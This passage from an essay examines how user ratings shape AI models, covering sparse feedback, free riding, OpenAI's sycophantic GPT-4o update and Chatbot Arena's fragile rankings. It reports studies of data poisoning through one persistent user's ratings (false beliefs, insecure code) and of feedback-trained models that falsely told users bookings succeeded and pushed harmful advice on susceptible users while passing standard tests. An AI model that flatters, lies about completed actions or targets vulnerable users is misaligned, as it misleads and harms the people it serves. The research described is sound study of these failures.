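| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the second-place model, a version of GPT-4, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two votes moved it into first place. As with reward models, the votes that moved the scores most were the least likely given the scores. The voters may have had good reasons, but an AI judge used by the researchers rated both preferences as atypical.

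The researchers chose the two votes after seeing all the results. Deleting two votes at random would almost certainly not have changed the winner. The leading models were also nearly tied, and Huang and colleagues found that rankings were more fragile where scores were closer. As in the evenly split release test, a very small change in the totals tipped a yes-or-no outcome. The scores themselves barely moved. For a user choosing between two almost equally good models, it hardly matters which one ranks first, although it may matter a good deal to a company that wants to advertise first place.

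Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is probably sturdier because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the top ones may have been further apart. In the basketball data, there is no doubt about who won each game, yet removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changes which team ranks first. This suggests that much of the fragility comes from close competition rather than from careless voters.

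Careless or dishonest votes can also distort rankings. Huang and colleagues cite two studies of this. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by as many as five places. Min and colleagues found that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. That is a lot of votes for one casual visitor, but a small group could easily cast them.

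### One persistent user

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user's ratings could change what a model tells everyone else. Their simulated user could only write prompts and rate the model's answers. The researchers mixed those ratings with a larger amount of ordinary feedback, trained a small open model on the combination, and then asked it questions without the user's prompts.

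In one experiment, the user supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples to try to train the model to treat a made-up animal as real. After training, the model chose a false statement about the animal over a true one 51% to 65% of the time, depending on how the user had worded the prompts, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer checking only for a loss of ability would have missed the problem.

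One user's ratings can change a model even when ordinary feedback far outnumbers them, contrary to what developers often assume. In another experiment, on false financial news, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 of the user's ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model chose the false headlines 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Success depended mostly on the absolute number of the user's ratings and much less on their share of the data. The researchers suggest that this is because the user's ratings all push in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do little to cancel them.

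This is consistent with how little feedback rare questions receive. People who rate recipes and cover letters aren't giving feedback on whether an imaginary animal exists, so the persistent user supplies nearly all the feedback on that question. One user's influence therefore depends on how many people give feedback on the same subject, rather than on the company's total number of users. Hardly anyone may give feedback on an obscure person, a local business or a little-used piece of software.

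The results were much weaker when the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing between two. With up to 2,000 of the user's ratings in the training data, the model generally went back to its earlier answers about both the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run where the user supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The exception was computer code, where 200 of 2,000 examples led the model to write an insecure version in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suspect it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact. If so, one user's feedback could more easily encourage flattery or sloppy code than teach the model a falsehood.

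The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the researchers report an effect of 11% on the forced choice about the animal and 5% in free answers. They call this comparable to the main results, but it looks much smaller.

These results took hundreds of deliberate ratings and a small model with about seven billion weights, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary user does by accident. The researchers could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, which vary. Meta left adversarial examples in its training data for hearts, but it filtered out near-duplicate prompts for its character chatbots, and that filter would probably discard much of what a single-minded user submits. Sampling also limits a user's influence. If a developer trains on only one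 rated conversation in a hundred, a user would have to rate about 10,000 answers for 100 of them to be used.

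## Why would anyone give careful feedback?

A careful rating takes more effort than a quick click, and almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Let c be the effort a user spends to rate one answer carefully, n the number of people who share the model, and v the value of that rating to each of them. The effort is worthwhile for the individual only if v > c, but it is worthwhile for the group if nv > c.

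Suppose 100 million people share a model, and a careful rating costs the rater one cent of their time and is worth a hundred-millionth of a dollar to each user. Together the users gain a dollar, a hundred times the cost, but the rater gets back only a millionth of the cent they spent. At the earlier rate of $20 an hour, one cent covers only about two seconds of work. Even if the rating took a full minute, the users would together gain about three times its cost.

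As Olson's theory predicts, a selfish user won't make the effort, but a slightly unselfish one might. Someone who values a stranger's gain at just over 1% of their own would value the group's dollar at more than a cent, and so would take the trouble. Careful rating is therefore possible in this model, but only from people who have a reason besides getting a better assistant for themselves.

The value of v in this example is invented. The real value depends on how many people have already rated similar answers and how well they rated them.

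### More ratings or better ones

Some rating errors are random, such as when a user hits the wrong button or is in a bad mood, and these tend to cancel out across many users. Other errors, such as those caused by a liking for praise, skew nearly everyone's ratings in the same direction.

Suppose a developer uses ratings to estimate what share of users would prefer answer A to answer B after thinking it over. If m people rate independently, the expected squared error of the estimate is

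b² + σ²/m

where σ² is the variance of a single rating and b is the bias that the raters share. When opinion is almost evenly divided, σ is about 50 percentage points. With no shared bias, the typical error is then 5 points for 100 ratings, half a point for 10,000 and a twentieth of a point for a million.

Adding a rating to a question that already has m ratings reduces the squared error by about σ²/m². The reduction is a hundred million times smaller for a question with a million ratings than for one with 100. The total benefit to all users also shrinks as the system grows. If the numbers of users and ratings both double, twice as many people benefit from the next rating, but each benefits only a quarter as much, so it is worth half as much to the group. People who don't rate a common question are free riding, but the group loses very little.

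Suppose careless raters choose the flattering answer five percentage points more often than they would on reflection. Collecting more careless ratings won't reduce that error. A million of them would have a typical error of five points, the same as 100 careful ratings.

If one person in that million takes more care, the bias shrinks by only a millionth, but the squared error falls about 20,000 times as much as it would from one more careless rating. The benefit of care also holds up better than the benefit of an extra rating as the crowd grows. When users and ratings both double, each user's gain from one person's care (v) halves, but twice as many users gain, so the total (nv) stays the same. The effort model therefore describes care much better than quantity.

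Careful rating removes only the biases caused by inattention. Someone who closely reads an answer about tax law may still miss a confidently stated mistake. A developer who knew the size of a bias could also subtract it from the ratings, but would need some careful ratings to measure it.

Ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude may contain a bias of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. An AI classifier flagged those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to an ex-partner. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs up more often than average, even where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where the classifier found that users'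 actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but those users had often expressed regret.

This fits the idea that people can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. A bias in clicks also may not reach the finished model. The researchers found that selecting answers with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones didn't much change how common such distortions were.

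### How often people rate

Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) reports only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. In the same sessions, users repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, or about 230 retries for every dislike. A retry may get the user a better answer straight away, while a rating offers what the paper calls "little immediate benefit".

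Google's own programmers also rarely rate their coding assistant. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 regular users of an internal assistant for nine weeks. These programmers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), or roughly one for every two people. An AI classifier detected positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, mostly negative. Nam and colleagues conclude that users weren't motivated to interrupt their work to give ratings. Yet these users had more reason than most to want the product improved. They expressed frustration mainly in messages that also told the assistant what to do next.

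Asking users for a rating may make them more likely to give one. Users of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, rated fewer than 2% of the reports they received, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). A tool for querying health data, described in *ClinQueryAgent* (2026), asked "Was this useful?" every time and got an answer in 47 of 354 chats, or 13%. That rate is much higher but still low, and it comes from 128 people testing a specialised tool, who may have been unusually willing to help.

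A click also reveals little about what was wrong with an answer. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of AI assistants to find out why people seldom explain the problem. One said, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it." Others could tell an answer was wrong but found it hard to say why, or checked only the general structure because verifying every line took too long. Several inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

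Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but they suggest that the effort c includes checking an answer and describing the problem, which an easier button wouldn't reduce. The effort model doesn't cover the users who didn't know they could give feedback, because they never considered whether it was worth the effort.

### Who rates

Users who give feedback may differ from those who don't. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 21% had worked in AI, machine learning or data science. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments, but both associations were weak.

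Cooper and Zafiroglu deliberately recruited people who had given feedback, so the survey's figure of 84% can't show what share of all users do. The skew towards men may also reflect who used ChatGPT at the time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that early adopters were disproportionately male and that the gap had narrowed dramatically by mid-2025.

Ratings from an unrepresentative group of users can mislead even if every rater is careful and honest. If 80% of answers satisfy the user, but dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate, only 44% of the ratings will be positive, however many users the product has.

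Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with a public dataset of answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They treated the scores as the truth and made the chance of feedback depend on the topic and on whether the answer was good. The plain average of the simulated ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when the researchers supplied rough figures for how often satisfied users rate answers and how much more often dissatisfied users do. Without those figures, similar corrections were off by 22 to 33 points.

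The simulation assumes that unhappy users rate more, which may not hold everywhere. In the *ClinQueryAgent* test, 62% of the ratings were positive. People who didn't rate seem to have fallen between the satisfied and dissatisfied raters, since they opened the tool's results 64% of the time, compared with 83% for those who gave a thumbs up and 50% for those who gave a thumbs down. With 47 ratings, these differences are only suggestive.

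### What the buttons leave out

Cooper and Zafiroglu also examined how the design of ChatGPT's feedback features affects what users contribute. Almost everyone who had used the features found them easy to use. Of the respondents, 76% had given a thumbs up or down and 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, but only 29% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe problems with their own use, or report bugs. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives.

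Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the interface discourages collective input. Each person rates alone and sends the rating to the company, with no way to discuss it with other users or submit a joint view. Users also can't change a rating after submitting it, even if they later find out that the answer was wrong. The researchers based this on their analysis of the interface and didn't test whether a different design would change what people say. Still, they identify a real obstacle to careful feedback, since the user with the business plan may discover the flaw a month after clicking thumbs up.

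Rating in private also removes some of the usual reasons for doing one's share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in small groups contribute partly to keep others' good opinion, and experiments confirm that this motive weakens as groups grow. With a feedback button, other users can't see who contributed.

### Showing people what others contribute

*Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities* (Chen, Harper, Konstan and Li, 2010) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on its users' ratings. The researchers told some users how many films the median user had rated. Users below the median then submitted 530% more ratings per month, while those above it submitted 62% fewer.

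The experiment shows that people respond strongly to learning what others do, but that this information can discourage the most active contributors. Telling users how their net benefit from the site compared with the average did not have this effect. Those with above-average benefits turned mainly to activities that helped other users.

AI developers could send similar messages, but a comparison with the median would probably backfire. In Google's sample, only about 120 conversations received any rating, so at least two thirds of the programmers gave none and the median was zero. Hearing this would give nobody a reason to do more, and every rater would learn that they were already doing more than their share. MovieLens users also get better recommendations by rating films, and the experiment counted how many films they rated without measuring how much thought they gave each one.

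AI can also change people's incentives to contribute. In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, Gans (2024) models a site like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions without pay and AI developers train on the answers. Gans concludes that AI is unlikely to reduce its own supply of training data, as critics worried it would by drawing questions away from such sites and causing them to decline.

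In the model, an answer benefits every contributor, whoever writes it. A contributor who sees a question can answer it now or wait in the hope that someone else will. Each contributor therefore answers only when the effort falls below some threshold. If an AI answers the easy questions, the next person is less likely to be able to answer the remaining ones. Waiting becomes less attractive, so the threshold rises.

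For example, suppose that contributors' personal effort is spread evenly between 0 and 100 minutes, an answer is worth 100 minutes to each of them, and waiting a round loses 10% of that value. Suppose also that the reputation gained by answering exactly offsets the effort common to all contributors. Gans's equation then gives a threshold of about 28 minutes. If an AI handles everything below 20 minutes, the threshold rises to about 38. People then cover a narrower range, from 20 to 38 minutes instead of 0 to 28, but take on harder questions, and people and AI together cover more than people did alone.

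The result depends on the personal reward for answering. Gans notes that contributions could fall after all if AI reduces the reputation people can earn, or if people resent giving companies free training data. Paying contributors would help less than one might expect, because pay also makes others more likely to answer, which gives each person more reason to wait.

The model doesn't transfer easily to ratings. It makes sense to wait for someone else to answer a programming question, because one good answer can settle it. A single rating settles almost nothing, and users who skip it usually aren't waiting for someone else to rate. The argument for waiting might apply to a rare question that a few careful ratings could settle. Even then, a thumbs-up earns no reputation, so users lack one of the rewards that keep people contributing in the model.

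### Is one rating too small to matter?

Someone who rates carefully for other people's sake assumes that a single rating can matter morally. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such small contributions matter, usually using more serious examples such as torture, pollution and factory farming.

Derek Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button. Each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by too little for any of them to notice, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit argues that imperceptible effects still matter morally, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On this view, a user who rewards flattery can't excuse the click by saying that nobody will notice its effect. In one of his formulations, though, people act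 wrongly only if they know that such acts together cause harm and believe that enough others will act the same way. That would excuse the many users who don't know what their clicks do.

Another mistake Parfit identifies is to credit each contributor with an equal share of the total. If four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, a fifth who joins them saves no additional lives, even though an equal share would be twenty. The fifth person should save ten people elsewhere if possible. Similarly, the millionth person to rate an answer about boiling eggs can't claim a millionth of the credit for a good answer. They would do more good by rating answers that few people have rated, or by checking an answer that others have approved without reading closely.

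Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), judges individual acts by their expected effects. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds, so buying a chicken leads, in expectation, to one more being ordered. The same reasoning applies to a contested release. One user's chance of changing the outcome is about 1 in n, but the outcome affects all n users. With the numbers from the effort model, a careful rating has an expected value of a dollar and costs a cent, so anyone who counts other people's interests equally should make the effort.

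Kagan also doubts that many acts can together make a perceptible difference if no single act ever could. The output of language models is partly random, which gives his view some support. In the earlier calculation, one switched vote among 10,000 raised the chance of answer A from 50% to 50.1%. No user could detect that change, but if the question is asked a million times, about a thousand of the answers will be different because of it.

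In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), Mark Budolfson objects that the expected effect of an act can be far below the average effect. Supply chains contain buffers. If a shop regularly throws away unsold meat, one purchase may only reduce waste slightly, and the customer may have good reason to think it won't affect the next order. Kagan's calculation works only if the rare large effects make up for all the times when nothing happens, and buffers can make those effects too unlikely to do so.

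Training on feedback has buffers too. Under Meta's cap on each AI character's share of the data, for example, another rating of a popular character might only replace a similar one. One vote also doesn't change the result of a release test with a wide margin. But unless users have some idea that a buffer will absorb their rating, it gives them no reason to skip careful feedback. Budolfson's objection is also weaker for rare questions, where developers have little surplus feedback to discard.

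Julia Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) rejects an assumption behind much of this debate, that an act can help only if the outcome would have been different without it. In her view, an act can help bring about a result as long as the result might still not happen, partly because too few people act that way. A careful rating can therefore help make an assistant more candid even if the assistant would become just as candid without it. The rating doesn't help if the assistant is certain to become candid anyway, or if the developer never uses it.

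On Nefsky's account, another quick rating of a common question is probably superfluous, but a shortage of careful ratings could well be part of the reason a model keeps flattering people. The account doesn't cover how much of a person's time such help is worth, however. Users also have little information about whether their own ratings help. Only 11% of the people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI said they had received any follow-up.

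## How do harmless choices add up to a model nobody wanted?

Even a careful rater judges one answer at a time. These ratings help determine what kind of assistant everyone gets, but nobody asks the raters what kind that should be. The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar mismatch in markets in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions".

Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line didn't earn enough to continue and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters. Travellers had only been choosing how to make each trip, but the sum of those choices determined the railway's long-term decision about whether to keep running.

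Kahn argues that if a hundred customers each choose x, and the market responds with some large outcome X, those customers would not necessarily have voted for X. In a passage that Futility Closet quotes, he warns that "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers choose can work against them. In Ithaca, the railway line provided both journeys and the assurance that a train would still run when snow closed the roads. That assurance was a public good for the whole town, but passengers paid only for the journeys they took.

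Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, writes that most Ithaca residents would have preferred to keep the train. But small decisions led to an outcome they didn't want only if they would still have chosen to keep the line after seeing what it would cost them. Odum applies Kahn's idea to the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost half their marshland between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of small conversions. He thinks the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if anyone had asked, but he cites no poll.

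It is risky to infer what people want from what they collectively produce. Schelling (1971) shows in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* how much the two can differ, and writes that "unregulated behavior does not necessarily reflect preferences about its results". Suppose black and white residents are both content in a mixed neighbourhood, but members of either group leave if their group's share falls below a quarter. A neighbourhood that starts with a 30% minority stays mixed, but one that starts with a 20% minority loses it altogether. The people who leave may add to a majority elsewhere and drive out the other group there. Once the areas are fully separate, nobody wants to be the first to move back. A visitor might conclude that the residents had wanted segregation, even though both groups were content to live in a mixed neighbourhood.

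Zeckhauser (1989), in *Reflections on Thomas Schelling*, recalls Schelling's everyday example of drivers who each slow down very slightly to look at something by the roadside and together cause a huge traffic jam. None of them wanted the jam, and drivers who don't look are still caught in it.

An AI assistant's flattery doesn't prove either that its users want flattery or that they would prefer something else.

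### Ten questions for comfort, ninety for candour

Honest ratings can mislead a developer even when all the users want the same thing. Suppose a million people share an assistant and each asks it 100 questions. They want comfort on 10 of them, perhaps after a bad day, and candour on the other 90. They give a thumbs-up to 5% of the comforting answers but only 0.5% of the candid ones, because people react more readily to a kind word than to a correct answer about a spreadsheet.

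| | Comfort | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per user | 10 | 90 |
| Share that users rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Ratings per user | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Share of all ratings | 53% | 47% |

About 53% of the ratings come from a tenth of the questions. If the developer trains the assistant to answer every question in the same style, and picks the style with more ratings, the assistant will be comforting. It will suit its users on 10 questions out of 100, while a candid assistant would have suited them on 90. All one million users would choose the candid assistant if asked.

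No user can correct this alone. The totals are 500,000 ratings for comfort and 450,000 for candour, and a user who rates all 90 of their candid answers adds about 90 to the smaller total. About 560 such people out of a million could close the gap, but they would have to know it exists.

The bias would still arise if each person had a private assistant that learned only from their own ratings, because those ratings would lean towards comfort in the same proportion. But an owner who noticed the problem could fix it by rating one or two candid answers highly, while the same ratings would have almost no effect on a shared model.

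The developer could fix it too, by weighting the ratings. Users rate one in 20 comforting answers and one in 200 candid ones, so each rating of a comforting answer would count 20 times and each rating of a candid answer 200 times. This turns 0.5 and 0.45 back into 10 and 90. The developer would have to sort the questions by type and know how often users rate each type. Users can't do this themselves because they never see the totals.

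The example simplifies a lot. Real users disagree about what they want, and a reward model scores an answer in light of the question, so it could learn to favor comfort for a grieving person and bluntness about a tax return. The problem arises only to the extent that what a model learns from one kind of conversation carries over to others. Evidence from Meta's chatbot suggests that this happens, since it became more cheerful and began saying "bye" after training on heart reactions that came largely from companionship and role-play.

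### How OpenAI released a sycophantic model

The best-documented case in a deployed product is the GPT‑4o update of April 2025. OpenAI published a detailed account on 2 May, a few days after withdrawing the update. The updated model complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year. For each one, it typically tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. This data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that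 the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are safe separately can do harm together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a plain one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on thumbs ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery has a net score of −0.7, so training discourages it. Changing the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 raises the net score to −0.25. An unrelated change that halves the penalty on the primary reward would also raise it to −0.25 under the original weights. A team testing either change alone would find that training still discourages flattery. With both changes, the net score is +0.125, and training starts to encourage it.

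OpenAI had four kinds of checks before a release, and none of them stopped this one. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused on harm that a malicious user might cause, but the users in this case had done nothing wrong. In the A/B test, the small number of people who tried the model seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

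OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague unease. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and has since called this the wrong decision. The people in the A/B test were in much the same position as the travellers to Ithaca, because their reactions to particular answers helped decide which model hundreds of millions of people would get.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

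OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. In its shorter first account, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also planned to offer several default personalities, because no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, and to explore "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the failure, and they are not evidence of what it did afterwards.

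OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes may each have played a part in this episode, though people often cite the episode as proof that thumbs-up buttons make models sycophantic. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly. Neither account gives results for the same model trained without the thumbs reward, the comparison that would show how much the ratings contributed.

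### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied feedback training in isolation the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

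The users made four kinds of request. Some wanted to talk through a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some wanted to book a ticket, unaware that the booking tool was broken. Others asked whether to try something risky, or asked political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, falsely telling users that their bookings had gone through, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

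In those tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore reran that setting with users who mostly preferred good advice. As few as 2% were susceptible, so they approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to use the background information it had on each user to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the susceptible users in harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

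The sensible majority offered no protection because the model learned from their ratings how to treat people like them. The ability to adapt to the situation would have solved the problem in the invented example about comfort and candour, but here it directs the harm at the people least able to resist it. It also hides the harm from anyone looking at averages, because a model that gives dangerous advice to 2% of users and good advice to the rest will look fine in 98 conversations out of 100. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, models trained this way scored the same as before training.

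The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove conversations it judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

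All the users were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful answers. They admit that the setting in which users ask about a risky choice is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do when some users give such feedback, but not how many real users would give it. The models were also small and from 2024, and the largest had 27 billion weights.

### Do people prefer the flattering answer?

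In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report experiments with real people. They first measured how often 11 models from seven developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on about 3,000 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and some 6,500 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

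In one exchange that The Decoder quotes from the study, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT‑4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues report that, on the requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more than the human respondents, who did so 39% of the time. They describe the Reddit results the same way, and the human rate there was zero, so they probably mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. These rates leave out answers that took no clear stance, which were most of a typical model's answers, but the researchers found the same pattern when they counted those answers in other ways.

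The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models could only answer that the writer was or was not at fault. The community had found fault in every case, so a model that guessed at random would also have cleared about half of the writers. This makes the Reddit figure hard to interpret, and the requests for advice are better evidence of flattery.

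The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the results describe only the models of that period. According to the preprint, they used the November 2024 version of GPT‑4o. That version came five months before OpenAI's update with the extra thumbs reward, and it already told people they were in the right when Reddit disagreed. The reward may have made sycophancy worse, but it can't have been the only cause.

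Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to see how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined they were the writer of a Reddit post and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what the writer had done. One of these also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

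| | Imagined conflict (tone varied) | Imagined conflict (source varied) | Real conflict (live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

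Participants who had imagined a conflict also wrote to the other person in it. Half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a disapproving one. A warmer tone made no significant difference to any of these results. People rated a reply more highly if they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

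These are substantial effects for a single conversation, but the comparison is between two extremes. According to the preprint, one version of the live chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable. There was no neutral version, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore don't show how people would have rated replies that pointed out a mistake without condemning them, as a friend might. Nor did anyone know who had been at fault in the conflicts people discussed with the live chatbot, so some of those who became surer of themselves may have been right.

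Each participant in the study saw and rated one of the two versions, and the approving version got higher ratings. The study is often summarised as showing that people prefer sycophantic AI, though nobody chose between the two. The experiments are more informative about feedback buttons, which also record a reaction to one answer, than about which assistant people would choose.

A rough calculation shows how training on such ratings can turn a mild preference among users into a very strong one in the model. In the live chats, the margin of error on the quality ratings implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the approving chatbot would beat a random rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. Under the formula for the effect of votes on behaviour, with β at 0.1, an assistant that started by approving half the time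 would end up approving about 97% of the time. Other rewards would normally limit this shift.

### Three explanations

People who agree that a model flatters too much can still disagree about why. Users may be caught in a collective action problem, the developer may have chosen a poor proxy for what users want, or users may be getting what they want. Each explanation calls for a different response, though none may be needed if users are getting what they want.

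A poor proxy best explains the GPT‑4o episode, at least as its immediate cause. There is no sign that users began rating answers differently that spring. OpenAI changed how it trained on their ratings, the model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI undid the change in about a day without having to persuade users to rate answers differently. The developer in the invented example could also repair the damage by reweighting the ratings.

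A developer's choice of a poor proxy can create a collective action problem for users if they would rather have a different model and none of them can get it alone. Users couldn't have prevented the result for that reason, but the developer chose the proxy and can most easily fix it.

The favourable A/B test and Cheng and colleagues' ratings suggest that users are getting what they want. Comfort is a legitimate thing to want from an assistant, and some people may want it more often than researchers think they should. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest, about as often as others said this of the disapproving one. People who like flattery because they mistake it for an impartial opinion haven't shown that they want to be flattered. Some of the Claude users mentioned earlier also expressed regret after acting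 on what the assistant had told them. However, the public backlash against GPT‑4o came from people who chose to complain, and they may have been no more typical than the people who press feedback buttons.

Following Kahn's argument, researchers could try to settle this by putting the large decision to people explicitly. They could show the same participants a flattering and a candid answer, record which one they rate higher, and then ask which style the assistant should use in all its future answers, both to them and to everyone. If people rate the flattering answer higher and also knowingly choose flattery as a rule, the explanation that they are getting what they want becomes much more plausible. If they rate the flattering answer higher but choose candour as a rule, their ratings are a poor guide to what they want.

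That result would not show whether the problem is collective. To find out, a developer could give some users a private model that learns only from their own ratings. If these users end up with the candid assistant they asked for, while those on the shared model don't, then sharing the model is causing the problem. If the private models also become flattering and their users regret it, the conflict is between what each person enjoys and what they want on reflection, and no agreement with other users would resolve it.

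Developers could also train the same model with and without the thumbs reward, a comparison missing from OpenAI's account. If sycophancy barely changed, its main source would be something else, perhaps the judgements of paid annotators or the text the model first learned from.

Survey answers about rules can also be unreliable, because most people like to think they can take criticism and may choose candour in a survey but dislike it in practice. A better experiment would make the choice binding for a month and then let people change it. If someone keeps the candid setting after a month of having an assistant criticise their plans, that is much stronger evidence of what they want than a thumbs-up or a survey answer.

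## What does pooling do when users disagree or exaggerate?

Experiments like these might show that some users really do want candour and others flattery. A shared model can't fully satisfy both groups, so the developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's feedback into one ranking, score or model. The usual way of training a reward model already includes such a rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose it.

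### A third answer can change the winner

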